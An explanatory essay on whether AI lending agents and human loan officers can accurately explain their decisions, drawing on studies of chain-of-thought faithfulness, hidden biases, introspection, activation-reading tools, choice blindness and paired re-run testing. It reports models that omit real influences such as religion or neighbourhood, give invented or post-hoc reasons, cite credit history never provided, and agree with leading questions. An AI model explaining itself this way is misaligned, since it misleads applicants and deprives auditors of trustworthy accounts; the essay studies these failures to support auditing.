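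Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, most of them newer, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When the hint led a model to its answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Some models seem to have improved, but the rates depend on how the cases are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by almost 13 percentage points.

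Hints about the model's earlier answers did worst, at 35.5%, which matters for a loan agent. If the freelancer's file shows that a previous run recommended refusal, a second run might lean towards refusing for that reason alone, but write an explanation about her card payments instead.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on seven models, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications instead of exam questions. Their software made pairs of applications that differed in only one respect. It then looked for differences that changed approval rates but appeared in the models' reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

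One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It didn't mention religion in either explanation. Across all the applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models approved applicants who wrote formally 3.3 and 4.4 points more often. If our freelancer wrote to her bank in a chatty tone, she could be refused in a close case because of it, and the log wouldn't show that reason.

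These effects are small, the models date from 2025, and their reasoning mentioned many other factors that influenced their decisions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is partly right, since no explanation lists every influence, and one that omits a hint may still describe the main steps accurately.

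There is also good evidence that the reasoning affects the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They added to each model's reasoning a sentence telling it to leave out a particular name, such as Einstein. The expected names appeared in more than 99% of lists before the change and in 7% to 44% after it, depending on the model and the sentence.

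But a model can also reach its conclusion before it writes its reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) showed that researchers could predict a model's answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed that activity towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support it. Whether the conclusion comes first presumably depends on the task. A model probably needs written steps to add up thirty deposits, but it may settle on a general verdict about an applicant before writing anything.

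The written reasoning would probably help the examiner find the misread income. If it includes the line "average monthly deposits: $2,400", the examiner knows which figure to check against the statements, even though nothing in the text marks it as wrong. But the reasoning may be hard to obtain. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because those models' reasoning isn't publicly accessible, and a bank that rents such a model may not receive the full text either.

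### Answers given after the decision

Hao and colleagues then asked each model why it had left out the expected name. They had inserted two kinds of reason, an absurd one (the model should avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans) and a plausible one (for example, pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name). The table shows how often the models gave the inserted reason.

| Model | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
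|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

The rest of the time, the models mostly gave a respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. A few answers described the inserted text, so at least some of the models could still read it. Hao and colleagues counted only answers that restated the inserted reason and attributed it to the model's own decision, so the rates may be somewhat too low. The situation was also artificial, because the researchers wrote the reasons themselves. Still, it is uncomfortably similar to the freelancer's memo. Two late payments are a respectable reason to refuse a loan, and a model that has learned from a lot of writing about lending could give that reason whether or not the late payments affected its decision.

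A model's reasoning may mention an influence that its visible answer leaves out. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. None of the 819 visible answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint. Searching for keywords is a crude method, since a model may write "professor" merely to restate the question. But a bank that kept its agent's memos and deleted the reasoning would probably lose the better evidence of what influenced the agent's decisions.

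An explanation that sounds frank isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing, were told the correct answer, and then explained how they had reasoned. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the one most affected by it. The paper concludes from 603 sessions that these explanations are better understood as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as a record of how the model judged. An AI loan agent that apologises for "relying too heavily on payment history" may likewise be producing the kind of apology that usually follows a complaint, rather than reporting how it made the decision.

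Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) provide some of the clearest evidence from lending in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They gave four small open models real mortgage applications that lenders had refused, and asked for a decision followed by reasons from a standard list of nine. They showed each application twice, once with its real neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority group, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income. The applications did not include credit history.

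One model, which its developers had adapted for finance, cited credit history anyway. Among Georgia applications that it refused in both versions, it cited credit history 52.6% of the time when the neighbourhood was majority-Black and 45.9% of the time when it was mostly white. That reason would be false in an American notice to any of these applicants, because the lender hadn't considered anyone's credit history.

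Another model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. In New York, the reason was a vague "other" in 51.3% of refusals when the neighbourhood was majority-Hispanic and 7.7% when it was white. An examiner who compared only approval rates would have missed this difference. Banks are more likely to use larger models. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that the neighbourhood may have mattered more than it would in a full application because financial details were missing.

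### Can a model report on itself at all?

There is also evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether their answer to a certain prompt would be an even number. They then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. If both had relied only on the examples, GPT-4o should have done at least as well.

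The design is clever, but it worked only on simple tasks. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behavior from 32.6% to only 49.4%. The models also struggled to predict anything that depended on a long piece of their own writing, such as a story. Reviewing three months of bank statements and writing a credit memo seems closer to writing a story than to the even-number task.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a test that is closer to what a bank's reviewers need. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to judge things such as whether a patient had heart disease or a person earned more than $50,000. Other models then predicted the verdict on a slightly different case, with and without the first model's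 explanation. The score is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation removes:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *a* is the accuracy of the predictions. An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of the errors, for a score of 25%. The scores in the study ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same verdict, even when the other models were stronger. However, 5 to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong.

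Suppose the loan agent explains that it doesn't count irregular transfers as income. The bank could use this explanation to predict which other freelancers' statements the agent will misread, and then check those statements. The explanation would be weaker evidence of why the agent refused the freelancer's own application, because an explanation that is right about most cases may be wrong about hers, and its wording won't show whether it is.

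In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic tested models' self-reports by changing their internal activity. He recorded the pattern associated with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. He calls the ability "highly unreliable".

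In another of his experiments, he inserted the irrelevant word "bread" as the model's own reply. When he asked about it, the model called it an accident. But if he also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional. This shows that the model was using its earlier activity to answer, not just rereading the transcript. But an artificial pattern in that activity was enough to produce a false account. An examiner in March could draw on the model's January activity only if the bank had kept the entire session and could still run it through the same model.

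*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injected-thought test on two large open models and found that detecting a change and identifying it are separate abilities. Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought 53.9% of the time at the most favourable point in the network, but it never named the right concept more than 13.9% of the time. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". An agent might similarly report that something was odd about the freelancer's file and then name the wrong problem.

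Training seems to help a great deal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which a little extra training raised detection of concepts planted by researchers to as much as 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2%, with no false alarms. Today's commercial models may therefore be able to report on themselves better than they normally do. But it is much easier to test whether a model notices a planted concept than whether it correctly recalls why one deposit didn't count as income.

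### Reading the activity directly

Developers can also examine a model's internal activity without asking it anything. This sometimes reveals influences that a sensible memo would be unlikely to mention. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) used analysis software to estimate how much each part of a loan application influenced several language models' decisions. On the American data, the loan's ID number influenced most of the decisions.

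A newer technique turns the activity into sentences. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested on three of Anthropic's Claude models. It consists of two modified copies of the model. One takes an activation, *h*, and writes a description of it, *z*. The other copy, *AR*, gets only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training reduces the average error:

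$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$$

If the second copy can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must contain real information about it. But the training objective doesn't penalize a false statement if the second copy can still use it to rebuild the activation. The descriptions do contain false claims about the text the model was processing, and *From Correlation to Cause* reports that further training doesn't make these false claims less common.

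Another difficulty is that a description can identify what a model registered without explaining its decision, as the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests. For the freelancer's file, a description might read "low income, freelance work, missed payments". This would suggest that the model had registered all three, but not which of them led to the recommendation. An activation oracle is more flexible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a specially trained version of the model that answers a chosen question about the model's activations. An examiner could in principle ask it which income figure the agent's model had registered, but the answer would also be text from a language model, and somebody would have to check it.

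Researchers are now testing these tools on more relevant problems. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measured whether the tools can reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model made something up without saying so. The paper's improvements raised the scores and reduced false claims, but training for too long made some results worse.

All these tools need access to the model's internals, which its developer has. A bank that rents a closed model through a vendor normally can't see the activations, so for now an examiner is unlikely to get this kind of evidence about the loan agent.

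### How the question changes the answer

Courts restrict leading questions partly because a witness may just agree. Language models have a similar weakness, which researchers call sycophancy. Young cites a study in which five leading AI assistants all shifted their answers towards what the user suggested. If an examiner writes, "You refused her because of her income, didn't you?", the agent may agree, and in this case it would be right. But it may also agree if the loan officer then writes, "It was the late payments, wasn't it?" The examiner could check for this by suggesting something that can't be true, such as a bankruptcy the applicant never had.

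The wording of a question can matter even when it doesn't suggest an answer. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) asked 20 models to explain refusals under fixed rules, including US rules on food assistance, student aid and public housing. One family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to exclude it, but the model that explained the refusal mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true, but if the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, it would have been refused again because of the home.

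Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% left the applicant in this position. The leading commercial models did much better. In 92 to 99% of refusals with several causes, they cited enough of the causes that changing those would reverse the decision. Asking for every rule behind the refusal, instead of a short explanation for the audit log, helped every open model that had room to improve.

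A different bank might refuse anyone with a monthly income below $3,000 and, separately, anyone with two late payments in a year. Its agent could truthfully answer, "Her income was $2,400." The freelancer would prove that she earns $4,200, and the bank would still refuse her over the late payments. An employee who had asked for every rule that applied might have been able to warn her.

A bank can also change the reasons an agent gives by changing its standing instructions. Agarwal and colleagues told one model to ignore the neighbourhood when it decided on mortgages. This roughly halved the gap in refusal rates, but the model began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, which it had not done without the instruction. In one Illinois comparison, for instance, it cited credit history in 56.8% of refusals against 44.3%. A bank that adds a fair-lending instruction should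 therefore check its agent's reasons again.

### What the agent can't see

The freelancer's score of 0.73 came from the separate credit-scoring model. If an examiner asks the agent why the score was low and the agent has no other information, it can only guess from what usually lowers credit scores. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested this kind of guess by asking language models to rank the factors in a credit model without showing them the calculated rankings. The language models' rankings generally matched the calculated ones poorly.

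The bank could calculate the main factors separately, for example as Shapley values, and have the agent put them into words. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system using a public set of 32,581 loan applications. They gave a small language model the four main factors in each case and told it whether each had raised or lowered the risk. In a case they audited, it described three of the four as raising the risk when they had lowered it. One case can't show how common such errors are, and a larger model would probably make fewer. But the model made these errors despite careful instructions, so Pratama and Tseng recommend checking the finished text against the numbers. For a notice with four standard phrases, the bank could skip the language model and have ordinary software insert them.

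The $2,400 might even come from a tool's error. Suppose a separate program converted the scanned bank statements into text but dropped a column of deposits, and the agent correctly added up the rest. If an examiner asked where the figure came from, the agent would answer "from her bank statements", and everything in its own record would support that. To find the missing column, someone would have to compare the program's output with the original page.

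## Is a loan officer's explanation more reliable?

Suppose the loan officer had added up the freelancer's deposits himself and got $2,400. When an examiner asks him in March why he refused her, he might well say "two late card payments", just as the agent did. Unlike the agent, he was there in January and may remember the file. But psychologists have been testing since the 1970s whether people can say what caused their own decisions, and the results are too mixed for an examiner to assume he can.

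### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make the best-known case for doubting people's explanations of their own behaviour. In their experiments, they changed one thing, measured whether it affected what people did, and then asked people what had affected them. In one, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When interviewers asked about it directly, nearly all the shoppers denied that it had mattered.

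In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs raised the rate of answers like "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers with reasons like "My mother uses Tide."

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a decision by judging which causes would be plausible, not by remembering how they made it. Such explanations are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. A language model seems to explain a refused loan in a similar way.

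The experiment closest to lending used a job application. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

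| Quality | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but so did people who hadn't read the file. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to our culture having clear rules about what counts as a sign of intelligence and much vaguer ones about what makes a person likable.

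A bank's lending policy is also a set of clear rules. An officer who refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income can presumably report that reason accurately. If he refused the freelancer because she "didn't seem reliable", his account of where that impression came from deserves much less trust.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection is properly about the process. A shopper may know that she compared the knit of the stockings without knowing why the last pair looked best. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't much help an examiner who suspects discrimination and is therefore asking about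 causes.

### Reasons for choices people never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

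People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, or at most 26% including those they said afterwards they had noticed. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some people praised features that only the substituted face had. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as mentioning a smile when the substituted face wasn't smiling.

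Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reported the same effect with jam and tea, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the faces experiment on computers in Singapore, and participants noticed 16.9% of the swaps as they happened.

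*Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) reports a financial version, in which 100 people built pension portfolios from brochures and then explained each fund they had picked. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the funds. Participants caught between 28.5% and 37.2% of the replacements, depending on how you count people who caught the first and so never saw the second. People who knew more about finance did better. The participants were students and professionals choosing pensions that didn't exist, so a loan officer looking at his own file would probably do better still.

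Later experiments suggest that people can remember their original judgments even when they fail to notice that those judgments have been changed. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, altered some of the ratings that 88 people had given to faces. The participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. But once they learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases.

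In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils had widened at unreported swaps as well as reported ones. Of the ten people who had never reported a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

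The result was weaker with black-and-white faces, which are closer to the 2005 design. With these faces, participants picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Real blindness may therefore be common when the options look alike and little depends on the choice.

This research gives an examiner more reason to trust people's memories but less reason to trust their explanations. Some participants knew that the choice wasn't theirs and defended it anyway, because someone in charge seemed to expect a reason. A loan officer who signed the agent's memo without reading the statements is in much the same position when asked why "he" refused the freelancer. The penalties for lying to an examiner may help by giving him a reason to say that he only signed the memo, but they can't help if he sincerely believes his own explanation.

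### When people do know

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence for the reliability of people's explanations. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each with nine listed features such as size or plot. They then reported how much each feature had influenced their choices, and the researchers estimated its actual influence from the choices themselves.

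The correlation between the reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an outsider and paid the outsider for guessing the weights accurately. The outsiders did worse than the people who made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This contradicts the job application study, where outsiders did just as well. The people evidently knew something about their own choices that an observer couldn't learn by watching.

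An officer comparing income, debts and payment history is doing a similar task, so his account of how he generally weighs them is worth having. But there are three reasons to be cautious about his explanation of the freelancer's refusal. The participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they answered straight afterwards, not two months later. They also described a pattern across 100 choices, and someone can be right about the pattern but wrong about a single case. Finally, the study covered only features on the list and didn't test whether people noticed an irrelevant influence, like the position of the stockings.

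People's accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves, reliably predicted who would be accurate. An examiner therefore can't identify reliable officers by how confident they sound.

### What sways loan officers

Economists have tested whether real loan officers' decisions are affected by things that shouldn't matter. *Clouded Judgment* (Cortés, Duchin and Sosyura, 2016) compared American mortgage decisions with local weather. Officers approved more applications on sunny days and fewer on gloomy ones. The effect was stronger where officers had more discretion and where review was less automated.

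The order in which loan officers review applications also affects their decisions. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Chen, Moskowitz and Shue analysed an experiment in which Indian loan officers reviewed real past applications in random order. Officers who earned a flat fee per file were less likely to approve an application if they had approved the one before, as if they thought good applicants were unlikely to come in a row. The researchers estimate that this reversed as many as 9% of those officers' decisions. Paying officers for good decisions weakened the effect.

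For *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (2016), Hanson, Hawley and colleagues tested for racial bias by emailing American loan officers under names that suggested a Black or a white customer. On balance, 1.8% of the officers discriminated by not replying to the Black customer. A Black-sounding name reduced the chance of a reply about as much as a credit score 71 points lower.

Discretion can also improve lending. In *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes* (2017), Fisman, Paravisini and Vig studied an Indian bank that rotates its officers between branches. Borrowers got more credit and repaid better when the officer shared their religion or caste. The officers probably understood these borrowers better, which helps the bank but not applicants from other groups.

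Taking away a loan officer's discretion doesn't necessarily remove his influence. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), Berg, Puri and Rocholl examined a bank that lent strictly by score but rewarded officers for the volume of loans. Officers whose customers fell just short of the cutoff tended to change the data and re-enter it until the score passed. Loans that took more attempts defaulted more often. Such an officer could truthfully tell an examiner that he approved the loan because the score was high enough.

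None of these studies asked the officers for their reasons, so the studies don't prove that the officers would have given false ones. But it is hard to imagine an officer writing "it was cloudy" in a credit file. If the weather tipped a close decision against the freelancer, the officer would have cited the two real late payments and would probably have believed that they decided it.

### What questioning a person still achieves

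An examiner may thus get a wrong answer from an honest officer. Even so, an interview can do several useful things that don't depend on his knowing what caused his decision:

| What questioning can achieve | With the loan officer | With the AI agent | What can make up for the agent's weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commitment to check later | He gives an account, and the examiner can hold him to it | Its answer binds nobody, and it may answer differently next time | A manager adopts the answer in writing |
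| Facts outside the file | He may remember a phone call or an instruction from his boss | It has only what the bank saved | Managers can report their own instructions, but not a call that nobody recorded |
| An admission of doubt | He may say he wasn't sure, or didn't check | It can state a level of confidence, which may mean little | The bank compares its stated confidence with its error rate |
| Exposure to a penalty | He risks his job, and prosecution if he lies | None | A manager who vouches for the answer takes on the risk |
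| Better conduct in future | He may open the statements next time | The conversation alone usually changes nothing | The bank changes the agent's instructions or software for every later file |

An officer's commitment to an explanation is useful even when he is wrong about himself. If he says he always opens the bank statements, the examiner can check the system's records. If they show that he closed the freelancer's file after 40 seconds without opening any attachment, the examiner has reason to doubt that he opened the statements in the other files he signed. A manager who signs the agent's answer commits the bank in the same way.

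Examiners should therefore ask about events at least as much as reasons. "Did you open the statements?" and "Did anyone tell you to cut back on personal loans in January?" are better questions than "Why did you refuse her?" Even Nisbett and Wilson allow that people know some facts that observers don't. In their example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because of the guests may only be guessing at the cause, but he knows whether his six worst enemies were there.

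The agent is weakest on facts outside the file. If the freelancer phoned in January to say that a client had paid her late, an officer who took the call might remember it. If only the agent handled the call and nobody saved a record, the information is lost, and a responsible manager can't replace it. For events recorded in the file, the agent's log is often more useful than the officer's memory.

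It is harder to compare how reliably officers and agents report doubt. An officer who says "I wasn't happy about that one" gives the examiner a reason to open that file first. Morris and colleagues note that people are often more confident in their better choices, so the remark is probably informative. But admitting doubt can also embarrass an officer or get him into trouble. An agent has no career to protect, and a bank can have it mark its confidence in every income figure. After a few thousand files, the bank can check whether the figures marked as doubtful were wrong more often than the others.

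Expecting to be questioned can also improve decisions that nobody ever asks about. In their review of accountability research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock found that people think most carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience with a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if people don't know the audience's views, and if the audience cares about accuracy and about how the decision was made. A bank examiner fits this description well. But loan officers who learn of an examination only after they have signed off on a loan are more likely to spend their effort defending what they did.

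A bank could write "an examiner may review this" into the agent's instructions, but it would have to test whether that helped. A better option is to correct how the agent handles irregular deposits, because a single correction applies to every later application. Changing the habits of 200 loan officers takes training, and some of them will go back to skimming. But a bad change to the agent also affects every later application, whereas some loan officers might have ignored it.

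### Do we ask more of software than of people?

People demand less transparency from human decision makers than from algorithms, as Bonezzi et al. (2022) found in three experiments. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that this kind of double standard is unjustified. They agree that transparency matters, but they think critics of AI overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their argument to two premises and a conclusion:

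1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, the worry is a mistake.

The first premise is clearly true of the freelancer's credit-scoring model, because the bank can rerun it with only her income changed and see how the score moves. Nobody can run that test on a loan officer, because he would remember the first file. The premise is harder to judge for the AI agent. Its explanations after the fact are probably no better than the loan officer's and may well be worse, but it can leave a fuller record. Morris and colleagues also found that people know more about their choices than experts expected, which counts somewhat against the first premise.

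The second premise is weaker. Hill rejects it because AI can be opaque in a different way from people, even if it isn't more opaque. Everyone knows from experience how people go wrong, so an examiner can guess that a tired officer skims files on a Friday afternoon, and check for it. Few would guess that an agent misreads bank statements only when the deposit column is narrow.

The second premise also doesn't account for how far a fault spreads. Our applicant can try another bank if one officer undercounts freelancers' income, but if ten banks rent the same agent, she may take the same statements to each and get $2,400 every time. If loan officers really are as opaque as the agent, that might be a reason to demand more of both.

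Zerilli and colleagues also argue that software should be held to the same standard of explanation as people. People justify their actions by giving beliefs, aims and reasons, and nobody asks a loan officer to explain how their brain produced a decision. They think explanations of software's inner workings are usually irrelevant too. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situations.

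Both sides are partly right about the $15,000 loan, because the freelancer and the bank's reviewers need different information. The freelancer only needs an ordinary human reason that includes the income figure, and a description of the agent's neural network would be useless to her. The reviewers have to find out which program dropped the column and when it started doing so, and they can't learn that from a list of reasons.

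This suggests that applicants should get the same standard of explanation whether a person or a program decides, but that banks should have to be able to trace a program's errors in more detail than a loan officer's. The stricter duty is fair because a program repeats its errors on every similar file, and because saving a log costs banks far less than recording everything a loan officer does.

### Does the freelancer have a right to know why?

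Comparing AI agents with people doesn't settle whether a bank owes anyone an explanation. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people have a moral right to one. On her account, a right exists when people need it to protect an important interest from a serious threat and protecting that interest isn't too burdensome. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to put your interests and values to those who make decisions about you, and to adjust your behaviour to the rules. People can't do either if they don't know what the rules are or how the decision-maker applied them.

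Vredenburgh thinks people should get both a causal explanation of the decision and a normative explanation of why the rules behind it are justified. The freelancer would learn from the normative explanation why the bank looks at three months' income, and she could argue that a full year would be fairer to someone whose earnings vary.

The argument is about hierarchical institutions that people can't freely leave. The lending system is hard to leave even if a borrower can go to another bank, because most lenders rely on the same few credit bureaus, and someone who needs a loan to fix a leaking roof can't avoid being judged by lenders. Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), an interview about her work, opens with banks that use AI to deny people credit.

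*Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) bases the right on trust, a basis that may suit private companies better. When the freelancer hands over her statements, she can't foresee everything the bank's software will do with them. Her consent makes sense only if she can trust the bank to account afterwards for what the software did.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that there is no such right, with rare exceptions. Depending on the version, they consider it superfluous, unobtainable, or not the best way to get what people want from it. All three objections have some force in the freelancer's case. If a competent reviewer adds up her deposits again, she gets her loan whether or not anyone explains the refusal. Perhaps nobody can find out why the model misread that page. And testing the agent on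 500 difficult statements would probably prevent more wrong refusals than sending 500 careful letters of explanation.

The first objection assumes that the reviewer will check the income. Someone reviewing forty refusals has no particular reason to doubt a plausible number, but the freelancer knows what she earns, so telling her the figure is one of the easiest ways for the bank to check it. The second objection doesn't apply to the figure, which is already in her file. The third is a good reason to test the agent, but the bank can do that and also write to her.

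This defence supports only a modest right to know the facts the bank used and the rule it applied. A right to know everything that led the model to its answer is much harder to defend. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, describe a persistent gap between what a meaningful legal right to an explanation requires and what machine learning can deliver. The modest right is also not specific to AI, since a loan officer can misread a bank statement too.

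## What can be learned by re-running and testing an AI agent?

An examiner who doubts the agent's account of why it refused the freelancer can re-run the decision instead of asking more questions. The examiner gives the agent the same file again and checks whether it makes the same decision. This wouldn't work with a loan officer, who would remember the file. A bank can re-run the agent's decision thousands of times overnight and change one fact in half of the runs.

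Suppose the bank runs the freelancer's application 100 times in a test copy of its system. In 70 runs, the agent reads her income as $4,200, the model scores her at 0.82, and the bank would lend. In the other 30, the agent reads $2,400 and the bank would refuse. The scoring model always gives the same score for the same inputs, so all the variation comes from how the agent reads her statements.

Deleting the two late payments leaves approvals at about 70 in another 100 runs. But when the bank restores the payments and retypes the statements in a plainer layout, it gets 100 approvals, so the layout caused the misreadings.

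### How many runs are enough?

A single re-run provides very little evidence. If the agent approves this file 70% of the time, it has a 30% chance of refusing the applicant again, which would look like confirmation that the first refusal was right.

More runs narrow the estimate. For an approval rate *p* and *n* independent runs, the usual 95% margin of error is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

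If the observed rate is 70% over 100 runs, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 61% and 79%.

It takes far more runs to tell two similar rates apart. The number needed for each version of the file is roughly:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

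| What the bank wants to know | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Does the result vary at all, if 30% of runs go the other way? | 5 (an 83% chance of seeing both results) |
| What is the approval rate, to within 9 points? | 100 |
| What is it to within 3 points? | About 900 |
| Does a change move it from 70% to 50%? | About 90 for each version |
| Does a change move it from 70% to 65%? | About 1,370 for each version |

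If each run cost ten cents, the 2,740 runs in the last test would cost about $274. They would only show how the agent treats the freelancer's file. To learn how it treats women, or people with irregular income, the bank needs to test many different files.

### Changing one fact in many files

A paired test compares the decisions on two applications that differ in one respect only. A bank could test whether applicants' names affect its agent like this:

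1. Take 1,000 real applications, including plenty that are close to the cutoff, since the strongest and weakest files will get the same answer whatever the name.
2. Copy each one and change only the name.
3. Run both versions through the same version of the agent, in random order, without letting it remember earlier files.
4. Count the pairs in which only the first name got the loan (*b*) and the pairs in which only the second did (*c*).
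5. Check whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain.

For the last step, McNemar's test calculates (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). If names made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. Arcuschin et al. and Agarwal et al. both used this test.

When two files differ only in the applicant's name, a single pair with different outcomes may be due to chance. If every file had a 70% chance of approval whatever the name, two runs would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), or in about 420 of 1,000 pairs, without any bias. Among those 420, a 220 to 200 split in which name was approved would be unremarkable, but 250 to 170 would be strong evidence that names matter.

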